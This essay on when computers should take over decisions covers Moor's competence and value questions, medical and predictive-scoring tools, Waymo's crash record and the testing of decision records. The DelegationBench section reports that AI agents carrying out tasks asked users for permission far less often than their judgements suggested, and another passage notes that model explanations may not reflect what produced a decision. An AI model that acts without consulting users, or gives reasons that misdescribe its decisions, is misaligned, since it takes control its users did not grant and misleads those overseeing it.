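# What to ask before a computer takes over a decision from a person: competence and value

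## The two questions and the argument behind them

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions online by answering questions from an AI chatbot called Doctronic, without seeing a doctor. Doctors review every order during the program's first phase, and the company expects to move to fully automated refills later, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

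Doctronic is on its way to becoming an automated decision maker, a computer system whose output settles what happens in a case. Such a system can be a program of written rules, a statistical score or an AI model. Delegation means giving it the power to decide a defined class of cases that a person used to decide. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College who later helped found the field of computer ethics, proposed two questions that people should ask when they delegate. The competence question is "what is the nature of the computer's competency and how has it been demonstrated?" The value question is why, "given our basic goals and values", it is "better to use a computer decision maker in a particular situation" than a person. Moor held that people must keep asking both questions for as long as the computer decides, and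 he warned that economic incentives would discourage them from doing so.

### Whether a computer decides at all

An obvious objection is that computers can't make decisions. Moor answers by separating two senses of "decide." In the narrow sense, to decide is to arrive at a course of action, whatever led up to it. Someone who picks a card during a card trick has decided in this sense. In the broad sense, deciding includes the work that leads to the selection, as when a checkers player looks over the possible moves, weighs them and chooses one on that basis. The objection is then that a computer decides only in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does.

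His counterexample is a checkers program by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. No computer could play by exploring every path through the game. Samuel put the number of choices at about 10⁴⁰, which at three choices per nanosecond would take 10²¹ centuries. So the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions that could result. The score was a polynomial, in its simplest form a weighted sum:

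score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x stands for a feature of the board, some configuration of pieces and squares, and each w sets how much that feature counts. Over many games, some against itself, the program adjusted the weights and tried other features from a stockpile. It started as a poor player and, by Moor's account, improved until it beat a human champion. The program was deciding in the broad sense, because it found the available moves, evaluated them and selected one based on the evaluation. Using a polynomial doesn't rule this out, since a person could choose moves by the same formula, only more slowly.

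Moor doesn't think that a decision has to be conscious either, since drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else. The example is a little weak, because a distracted driver is still a conscious being who could start paying attention, and a critic might say that this is what makes the decisions hers. But the rest of the argument depends little on this point. It mainly requires that something selects an action by analysing the options, and that the action affects somebody.

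Someone could accept all this and still object that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor replies that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Power depends on position and authority. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and gets it through an election. Citizens use a president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. In the same way, people can give a computer decision-making power and use it for their own purposes, and the computer will still be making the decisions.

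An organisation can give power to a system with almost no ability, and a very able system may have no power over anything.

Moor insists on the word "deciding" partly because he thinks it is accurate and partly because other descriptions lead people to underestimate how much control they are giving up. "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control," he writes. People are still tempted to use milder words. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company's proposal describes the work as "repetitive administrative tasks", but the legal terms let the software "authorize the renewal" of a prescription, which a pharmacist then fills.

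### Competence is something to find out

If computers can decide, how well can they do it? Mathematical logic sets some limits. The best known is the halting problem: no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. But people seem to face the same limit, and on complicated cases Moor suspects that computers would do better than they would. So limits of this kind are no help in choosing between a computer and a person. The useful comparison is between the two of them on a given task, and about that he makes three claims:

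- How able a computer is at a given intellectual activity is essentially an empirical matter.
- People can gather evidence that determines its level of ability.
- For most intellectual activities, nobody yet knows whether computers will one day match or exceed people.

In 1958, the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell asserted that machines would "in the visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded in 1972 that further significant progress was extremely unlikely, because people grasp a whole situation at once in a way that nobody can program. Moor thought both claims went beyond the evidence. Early failures prove little, since any young science has them, and an ability may rest on something computable even if people don't notice how they exercise it.

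One of his examples of how narrow competence can be is DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer data. For certain families of molecules it was an expert, even compared with the best people. In most areas of chemistry, it chose hypotheses no better than a novice would. Asking whether DENDRAL was competent at chemistry would therefore have been pointless, and a demonstration on one family of molecules would have been no evidence about the others.

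This is why the competence question asks both what the computer is competent to do and how that competence has been shown. People need to answer the first part before they can ask the second. Moor imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff, when it has only worked out which 20% have the least seniority. The computer may have sorted the list correctly, but no one has any evidence that it can judge whether the firm should cut jobs, because it has never done so. Moor writes that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until somebody has rigorously tested the computer's competence.

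### Clear and fuzzy standards

Evidence of competence comes mainly in two forms. One is the decision record, a tally of past decisions marked right or wrong. The other is justification, the reasons a decision maker gives, which others can examine. How much each should count depends on the kind of decision.

When standards are clear, people can mark each decision, or each series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. Moor's example is betting on horses. Each horse either wins or loses, so after a number of bets, preferably in varied conditions, the bettor has a record. If he routinely picks winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how, and if he keeps losing, his explanations don't make up for it. Justifications matter only when there is no record or people have some reason to distrust it.

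Checkers also has clear standards, though they apply to whole games rather than single moves. Moor was impressed that Samuel's program had beaten a champion, but he thought it would need a substantial record against a variety of opponents to establish its competence.

When standards are fuzzy, competent judges disagree about which decisions are correct, so nobody can count up a professor's "correct" and "incorrect" grades. But a colleague can read the professor's reasons for a particular grade and judge whether they hold up. The fuzzier the standards, the harder it is to build a clear record, and the more an assessment of competence depends on the reasons given for each decision.

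Moor's example is MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, often before the laboratory had positively identified the organism. It contained more than 200 rules, each linking a set of preconditions to a conclusion or an action. MYCIN could show why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached its conclusion, so a physician could check the reasoning without knowing the program's overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because the experts disagreed among themselves about some therapies, and Moor doesn't say how often they would have accepted one another's recommendations.

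Most decisions lie somewhere between the bettor's and the professor's, and a single job can include both kinds. Renewing a drug that interacts dangerously with another one the patient takes is plainly a mistake. But careful doctors might disagree about whether a patient who feels well should have a blood test before the next refill.

A third source of evidence is how the system works inside. Moor thinks people could do without it in principle, since they trust human experts on their performance without examining how their brains work. In practice it helps a good deal, because a program that generally performs well may contain bugs that its record hasn't yet exposed. He sees less use in asking whether the computer decides the way people do. Samuel's program looked ahead as human players do but scored positions in a way they don't, so the answer depends on how one describes the program.

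### Why the responsibility stays with people

Competence is only the first step. Moor then takes what he calls an instrumental view. He argues that people should use a computer decision maker where doing so better promotes their values and accomplishes their goals, and that they have to find out case by case whether it does. He therefore rejects three blanket maxims, including the one that computers should never make decisions humans cannot override. He also considers the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's objection, that computers always judge on bases no human being should accept, to be unproven. The one prohibition he keeps is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or how to rank them, because people judge every other decision by them.

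That line is harder to maintain than it looks. Moor assumes that basic goals stay fairly constant and that "we" share them, yet two people with the same evidence and different priorities can give opposite answers to the value question. Priorities also get into ordinary software without anyone deciding they should. Six years later, in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor gave the example of SABRE, an airline reservation program that sometimes suggested an American Airlines flight when a better one was available. Even a programmer who wants a neutral list has to choose an order for the flights.

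People keep the duty to ask both questions because only they can be legally and morally responsible for the outcome. The computers Moor has in mind may cause an outcome, but they are not persons, and "one cannot sue a computer." The people who gave a computer its power have to answer for how it uses that power.

He calls this a continuing responsibility as well as an initial one, because he ties competence to particular times and value to a particular situation, and both change. New kinds of cases arrive, the supplier changes the software, and the people who used to make the decision lose practice or leave, so an answer that was right on the day of the handover can go out of date.

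### Advice, approval and acting alone

How much control people give away depends on what they do with the system's output. There are three basic arrangements:

- The system advises. It produces a recommendation or a score, and a person works out the decision, with or without it. MYCIN was built for this.
- A person approves. The system produces a finished decision, and nothing happens until a person agrees. Doctronic started out this way.
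- The system acts alone. Its decision takes effect without anyone's agreement. Somebody may review it later, or check a sample every month, but by then the patient has the pills.

Approval is the awkward case because the person formally has all the power, but the system has done most of the deciding, in the broad sense. She can override the system, that is, replace its decision with another, but it has already gathered the facts, evaluated them and made a selection. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors are in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work." How much power the approver keeps depends on whether she has the time and information to disagree, and whether she ever does, because a system whose every decision is approved is in effect acting alone.

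The arrangement also affects what a record is evidence of. When physicians screen every order, good patient results reflect the errors the physicians caught as well as the software's judgement, so they can't simply be treated as a record of the software on its own.

### What has changed since 1979

In 1979, Moor wrote that computers had nowhere near the general intelligence of an average human being, and that there was no strong evidence they soon would. His example was a pun, a sentence in which Christopher Columbus had "global recognition" that no computer ever had. He remarked that people see the several meanings at once, while computers lack this ability. His description fit the computers of his time, but current language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, can explain the pun.

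His first two claims don't depend on the state of the technology, and they hold up well, but gathering the evidence has become harder in some ways. Anyone with medical training could read MYCIN's rules one at a time. A language model has no such written rules. Its behaviour comes from training and depends on billions of numbers that people can't read as reasons. Moor anticipated something like this in 1985, when he wrote about calculations too large for people to inspect. His example was the proof that four colours are enough for any map, which took more than a thousand hours of computer time. Mathematicians could examine any part of it, but in practice not the whole.

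MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its recommendations. A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any decision, including a bad one, and those reasons may not describe what produced it. A reader can still judge whether the reasons support the decision, as a colleague does with the professor's grades, but they are a weaker guide than MYCIN's explanations to how the system will handle the next case.

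The breadth of general-purpose models also makes it harder to answer the first half of the competence question, what exactly the system can do. Samuel's program played checkers and MYCIN dealt with infections, so their designs showed roughly what they were for. A general-purpose model can give a competent-sounding answer to almost any question, and nobody can tell from its design exactly what it can do.

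## Stating the decision and what the system really does

People who want to hand a decision to a computer should first write down what they want done, before they test the system. After a test, it is tempting to describe the job as whatever the system did well.

The description needs to cover five things:

- which cases the system will handle
- which actions it may take
- when it must pass a case to a person
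- who decides now
- what the decision is for

It's better to describe the cases by facts that a clerk can check on the file before the system runs, such as "the applicant has one employer and has sent three payslips," than to call them "simple claims." People can disagree about which claims are simple, and when the system gets one wrong, its supplier can say that the claim wasn't simple.

The actions need the same care, because a system that may approve a claim but must leave refusals to a person has much less power than one that may do both. For each action, the office can choose whether the system advises, acts with a person's approval, or acts alone.

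The conditions for passing a case to a person have to allow for facts that nobody anticipated. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives an example from software that assessed whether people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered that a person had none, because the person was an amputee. A human decision maker would have seen the absurdity, but the software had no field for the amputation.

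The answer to "Who decides now?" is rarely one person. Hiring, lending and admissions usually follow procedures that involve several people, and some of the steps protect the applicant. For example, a loan applicant can tell a loan officer that her credit file contains a mistake, but an automated application may give her no way to do so. If the description of the current procedure mentions only the officer's final decision, the lender may remove the chance to correct the file without deciding to.

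The purpose of a decision can also get lost, and where this happens depends on how the decision rule gets into the software. When programmers translate written rules into code, they have to settle the meaning of vague rules themselves, which amounts to making policy. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples, can imitate past human decisions. An essay grader built this way might reward sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to have, without checking whether the argument makes sense. Machine learning can also predict an outcome, and the purpose is lost if that is the wrong outcome to predict.

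### Claimed and actual competence

In Moor's layoff example, the spokesman says the computer decided whether to cut jobs, how many to cut and whose. People decided whether to cut jobs and how many, and somebody also chose seniority as the basis for deciding whose. The computer was competent at sorting employees by length of service, but the spokesman presents it as competent to judge what the company needed.

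The announcement is convenient for the managers, since nobody has to defend the layoff. But Moor thought deception was only part of the problem, because a computer's users may also believe it too readily. When he wrote, computers already made part of some decisions about launching nuclear missiles.

His two questions about competence, what it is and how it has been shown, suggest a test with three steps:

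1. List the outputs that the system could have produced. If "no layoff" wasn't one of them, the system didn't decide whether to have a layoff.
2. Change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the output changes. The seniority program would produce the same list after a year of record profits.
3. Ask for results on the kind of case that the claim is about. A thousand correctly sorted lists are evidence about sorting.

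A system can pass the first two steps and still perform much worse than its supplier claims. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool from Epic, a large American health software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would get 0.5. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study measured its AUC at 0.63. The tool did estimate the risk of sepsis, but much less well than Epic claimed. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

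### When a system predicts the wrong thing

Many systems predict a proxy target, a measurable substitute for the outcome that matters to the decision. For example, police forces that want to predict crime often predict arrests, because they have records of arrests but can't observe all crime.

The best-known case is an algorithm used in American health care to pick out patients for extra help with complex health needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm chose patients by predicting how much their care would cost. Sicker patients generally cost more, but health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores for the same level of illness.

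Removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to an estimated 46.5%, according to figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* takes from the study. The study's researchers then built a corrected algorithm whose predictions were much fairer and more accurate, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports. They cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical center, and that other versions might behave differently.

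*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional accuracy test would have cleared the model, because cost is easy to measure and a reliable guide to how much care people use. To find the problem, somebody had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* puts that question at the first stage, when developers define the model.

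The textbook chapter raises the less charitable possibility that the health system really wanted to cut costs, regardless of who benefited. In that case, cost was an accurate target for a goal that many patients would object to, and a better proxy wouldn't settle the argument. This is a good reason to write down the purpose separately from the quantity the system predicts. Then people can see whether they are arguing about the goal or about how to measure it.

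### Seven recurring failures

Mismatched targets are one of seven failures that Wang and colleagues find in what they call predictive optimization. They use the term for systems that apply machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person from the prediction. The failures are:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because she is moving to another city, tutoring won't help.
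- The target may not match the goal, as with cost and health needs.
- The training data may not match the cases. Developers built one US pre-trial risk tool from 1.5 million cases, but in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. The tool's thresholds therefore lead courts to detain too many people.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending that had access to 137.
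- Error rates differ between groups. If two groups reoffend at different rates and a given score means the same risk in both, the tool can't also produce equal rates of false alarms. This is a mathematical result, so better engineering won't remove it.
- People can't effectively contest the decisions. In the Netherlands, a welfare fraud system led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, and eventually the whole cabinet resigned.
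- People change their behaviour to suit the system. A proposed score for allocating donor kidneys would have favoured patients whose own kidneys failed at a younger age, which gave people a reason to look after their kidneys less well. This was one of the reasons the proposal failed.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and chose eight to study in detail. They found some evidence of all seven failures in each of the eight, though the evidence varies. For Velogica, which scores life insurance applicants, it is partial or circumstantial on every point. The researchers attribute this to companies' secrecy and a lack of published studies. They chose the eight for their high stakes, wide use and available documentation, so the results don't show how common the failures are among predictive systems in general.

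They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers justify them, and they provide 27 questions for developers to answer. They ask for less justification when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday. Software that applies hand-written eligibility rules falls outside their definition because it doesn't learn from data or predict anything, though they don't claim that it is therefore legitimate.

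### Preconditions, and where the two accounts disagree

*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) starts from the failings of people. Officials forget things, get tired and have prejudices, and groups of them fall into groupthink. The paper compares human habits and procedures to algorithms that can be harder to inspect than digital ones. The question is then which kind works better for a given task.

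In its summary of the article *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, the University of Pennsylvania's law school lists three preconditions for moving a task from people to machine learning. Coglianese also explains them, with examples, in a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures.

The goal has to be clear enough to express mathematically. An agency that only wants accurate decisions about benefits can set the algorithm to minimise errors. If it also wants to be fair to racial minorities, it has to define fairness, for example as awards in proportion to each group's numbers or as equal rates of wrongful refusal, and decide how much accuracy it would give up for it. A badly specified goal can defeat its purpose. US regulators once set standards for medicine containers that children couldn't open, but many adults also struggled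 to open them and then left them open.

Training a system also requires data from many similar cases. An agency might find enough X-rays to train a system that judges whether miners qualify for black lung benefits. It would struggle to find enough similar asylum cases, because applicants must show a "well-founded fear of future persecution" and can do so in countless ways.

The data must also resemble the cases the system will decide, and stay current as the world changes. An economic forecasting algorithm might have been of little use in the sudden pandemic recession.

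An agency needn't meet these conditions perfectly, but there is little point in going further unless it meets them at least minimally. Even then, it has to show that the new system improves on the old one.

Wang and colleagues presume that a predictive system is illegitimate and put the burden of proof on its developer, whereas Coglianese and Lai do not and want officials to decide case by case. A system can have problems, as long as it is, in the words of the ACUS report, "just better than the status quo." On this view, an agency might reasonably adopt a biased algorithm if its staff were more biased.

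They also disagree about how often anyone can make that comparison. Coglianese and Lai treat good data as a condition that some agencies will meet. Wang and colleagues doubt that many can, because past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. A lender learns only whether the people it lent to repaid, and an employer learns only how the people it hired performed. Because of this problem, called selective labels, a good score on past data may be weak evidence of how well a system predicts for the people the old process turned away.

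Wang and colleagues seem right to ask for the justification first when a system predicts people's futures from records like these. But they mostly compare systems with their developers' claims, and an office that rejects a flawed system still has to decide its cases some other way. They partly accept this point, allowing that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

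### Agents and written limits

The question of when to pass a case to a person is more pressing with AI agents, AI models that can send emails, edit files and make purchases on someone's behalf. Users can write down the limits in advance or rely on the agent to judge when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested models in both situations.

The main benchmark relies on judgement. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash is reasonable because the user can restore it for 30 days, but deleting it permanently is harder to justify. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and ten models answered each one five times.

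The models agreed with the students' majority label between 50.6% and 73.4% of the time. Each student matched the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios, so the standards here are fairly unclear.

Agreement was also a poor measure. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. For a version of the second step in the layoff test, the benchmark contains 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one important feature, such as whether the user can undo the action. The keyword rule changed its decision in only 9 pairs. The models shifted in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of the 48 pairs, so even the best often failed to respond to a feature that was supposed to matter.

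In a further experiment, the models had to carry out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools instead of judging a proposed action. Every model asked the user less often than its judgements would suggest. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of this gap isn't clear. But an office that only asks a model when it would consult a caseworker could badly overestimate how often the model will do so.

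Models did much better with written rules. Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies, for example that the agent may reschedule a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. Their accuracy, averaged over the cases where the agent should act and those where it should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. Apart from a few invalid responses, all the mistakes were unnecessary questions, and no model attempted an action that the policy didn't allow.

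These conditions were easy because each rule had at most two yes-or-no tests and the model had every fact it needed, whereas a benefits claim may contain documents that contradict each other. The cases also differed from the ambiguous ones, so the gap between the two sets of results doesn't measure exactly how much a written rule helps. Still, the gap is a good reason to replace "ask if you're unsure" with specific conditions wherever possible.

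The agent's questions also need to be designed. When a model asked a simple permission question and got the reply "yes", it went ahead 97.5% of the time. When it had asked about timing, it went ahead only a third of the time after the same reply, because "yes" didn't answer the question.

### A statement for a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office pays a monthly supplement to people on low incomes and wants an AI agent to decide some of the claims. The agent would read documents and apply written rules. It wouldn't predict anyone's future, so Wang and colleagues' presumption against predictive systems wouldn't apply, although their points about unfamiliar cases and contesting decisions still would. The office could fill in its statement like this before any test. The order of priorities under "Purpose" is a choice about values that the office has to make itself.

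| Item | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a new claim meets the written rules for the supplement, and how much to pay. |
| Cases covered | New claims from adults who live alone, have one employer or no earnings, apply before the deadline and send every required document. |
| Cases left to caseworkers | Late claims, which are valid only if the claimant had "good reason" for the delay. Claims from self-employed people. Claims where two adults may share a household. Any suspicion of fraud. |
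| Permitted actions | Approve a claim and set the payment. Refuse a claim, naming the rule and the document that led to the refusal. |
| Forbidden actions | Stop or reduce an existing payment. Change a claimant's records. Contact anyone other than the claimant and the caseworker. |
| When to pass a covered case to a caseworker | Two documents disagree. The claimant mentions something that the form has no field for. No written rule settles the point. The claimant asks for a person. The agent names the condition and asks one specific question. |
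| Who decides now | A caseworker decides, and a senior caseworker hears appeals. Claimants can correct their files at any stage, and will keep both rights. |
| Purpose | Pay the right amount, on time, to everyone who qualifies, and nothing to anyone who doesn't. Saving staff time comes after that. |
| What counts as correct | The result that senior caseworkers reach after a full check of the claim against the rules. Matching past decisions isn't enough, because some of those were wrong. |
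| Claimed competence | Reads payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreements, and applies the income and residence rules to them. Nobody claims that it can judge honesty, hardship or "good reason". |
| Evidence so far | None from this office. The supplier's results come from other offices with other forms. |
| Human baseline | Blank until the office has measured its caseworkers' errors on the same claims. |
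| Who is responsible | The head of claims, who signs this page and reviews it whenever the rules, the software or the kinds of claim change. |

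## Testing competence where outcomes show who was right

In the benefits office's statement, the lines for the evidence for the agent and the human baseline are almost empty. Where a later event or a full check shows who was right, the office can fill the evidence line with a decision record. It then has to decide how long the record must be, which cases to include and what counts as a mistake.

### How long a clean record has to be

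Suppose the office wants evidence that the agent gets fewer than 1% of claims wrong. It checks 50 decisions and finds no mistakes. An agent that got exactly 1% wrong would pass this test 61% of the time, so the office has learned very little.

To find out how many cases would be enough, call the failure rate p. The chance of getting one case right is 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, the chance of getting n right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The office wants a run so long that a system failing at rate p would manage it only 5% of the time:

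(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3. When p is small, the bottom is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p, or 300 cases for a 1% failure rate and 3,000 for a rate of one in a thousand.

People usually describe such a result as "95% confidence." It means that a system with a failure rate of p or more would produce a clean run this long at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the office knew beforehand.

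Each mistake makes the test longer:

| Mistakes found | Cases needed | If p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/p | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/p | about 775 |

If the office fixes the cause of a mistake, the earlier cases are a record of the old version. If it wants to carry on counting from where it was, someone has to argue that the fix changed nothing else.

The formula also assumes that the test cases come from the same mix as the live ones and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The second assumption is often false for software. If the agent misreads one payslip from an employer, it will probably misread that employer's others too, so 300 payslips from ten employers are much weaker evidence than 300 from different employers.

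### What 271 million driverless miles show

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

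Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before launch.

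A decade later, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has driven almost the distance in the first calculation, most of it after launching. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing a serious injury or death, which is about 3 of these serious crashes instead of 58.

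These percentages depend as much on the human crash rate as on the cars' crash rate. Waymo's researchers calculated the human rate from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where the cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes, they weighted each part of a city by how much the cars drive there. They raised the human count of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that never reach the police. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by everyone's mileage would have made people look almost twice as safe as an equally safe fleet that records each of its own vehicles' crashes.

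The human figure for serious injuries isn't corrected for unreported crashes, which probably makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. The mileage data aren't detailed enough to adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for judging how Waymo affects safety on a city's roads, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want a comparison with careful drivers. Their crash rate can't be calculated in the same way because nobody knows how many miles careful drivers drive.

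*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the same conclusion. The institute, a research group that car insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate for the remaining crashes was 68% lower than the human rate, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study still relied on crash reports from the companies and on mileage that Waymo volunteers. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate their crash rates.

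The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars by late August 2026. In two, both before the June cut-off, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, in Dallas in August, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown into the side of a Waymo.

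At the human rate in the RAND report, 271.3 million miles would result in about three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have two or fewer about 42% of the time, so two is no sign of a difference. With two failures, the table's 6.3/p requires 578 million miles, more than twice what the cars have driven. This is only a rough comparison, because the RAND rate covers every kind of road and vehicle and counts deaths, not fatal crashes. But Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to show an effect on deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate comparison for them.

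The two deaths belong in the robotaxi record even though the cars weren't at fault, because the human rate counts every death, whoever caused it. Leaving them out would be fair only if the human rate also left out deaths in crashes where the human driver wasn't at fault.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Driving is easy to score in one way, since we can see after every trip whether the car crashed. Many other decisions have the problem of selective labels that lenders and employers face, where outcomes are known only for the people who got the loan or the job.

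Bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If she releases him, the court learns whether he comes back and whether the police arrest him again. If she jails him, he can't reoffend, so nobody learns whether he would have. So when a system recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, there is no outcome to test that recommendation against.

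Scoring the system only on released defendants doesn't solve the problem, because the judge sees things that aren't in the file, such as a family that has come to court to support the defendant. Suppose she releases young men with long records only when she sees something reassuring. The men she releases will then do better than the men she jails would have, and a system that learns from them will underestimate the risk of other men with similar files.

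Researchers have several ways round this, all of which need an extra assumption or extra data:

- They can compare decision makers who differ in strictness.
- They can estimate the missing outcomes from similar people whose outcomes are known. This fails if the judge had a good reason, invisible in the file, for treating them differently. A more cautious version calculates the result twice, once as if all the missing outcomes were bad and once as if they were all good, and reports the range.
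- They can let chance decide some cases. A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, and count the losses as the price of the information. A court would find it much harder to justify doing this with defendants.
- They can look for the outcome elsewhere. An applicant whom one bank refused may have borrowed from another.

The first method tests a system against a strict judge by using the defendants a lenient judge released. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 reoffend. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 reoffend. Researchers start with the lenient judge's 900, because they know which of them reoffended, and remove the 100 the system rates most dangerous, as if it had jailed them. If 60 of those 100 reoffended, the remaining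 800 include 120 reoffenders, so the system did better than the strict judge, whose 800 included 140.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges in this way to study bail in New York City, and estimated that an algorithm could cut crime without jailing more people. The method can only test a system that is at least as strict as the most lenient judge, because there is no record of what the defendants jailed by that judge would have done if released.

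The benefits office has a similar problem with refusals, since a claimant who gives up after a wrong refusal leaves no sign that it was wrong. But here most of the evidence needed to judge a refusal is in the documents, so senior caseworkers can fully check a random sample, whether or not the claimants appealed.

### Why a good record may not carry over

A system's record is evidence of its competence in the conditions where that record was collected. Waymo, for example, compares its cars with human drivers only on city streets, because it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101,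 and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Similar incidents in the spring had already led Waymo to pause freeway rides and recall nearly 3,900 vehicles. After the ban, the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

The city record gave no warning of this because it didn't cover freeways and it counted crashes, whereas Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. The incidents also show how failures can cluster. Three cars made the same mistake at the same place, which three human drivers acting independently would be unlikely to do.

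The system can change as well as the conditions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, argue that a test result applies to the model together with the software around it, the environment and whoever gave it authority. In one study they cite, changing the commands and feedback that a coding agent received altered its performance, though the model stayed the same. An office that buys an agent with a good record and connects it to different software therefore has to test the combination. Waymo's record has a milder form of the same problem because it combines miles driven with many software versions.

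Test cases can also leak into the text a language model is trained on. If that text includes a public test and its answers, the model may reproduce the answers from its training. The safest test cases are private or arose after the model's training ended.

A leak can be harder to spot than that, as with Epic's sepsis tool. University of Michigan researchers ran the 2021 study that contradicted Epic's claims, using 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. At the alert threshold they examined, the tool flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was correct.

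In 2024, another Michigan team found that the tool did about as well as chance when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection, so much of the tool's apparent skill seems to have come from data that reflected the doctors' own suspicions. Such a tool can look accurate on past records but be of little use to a doctor who wants an early warning.

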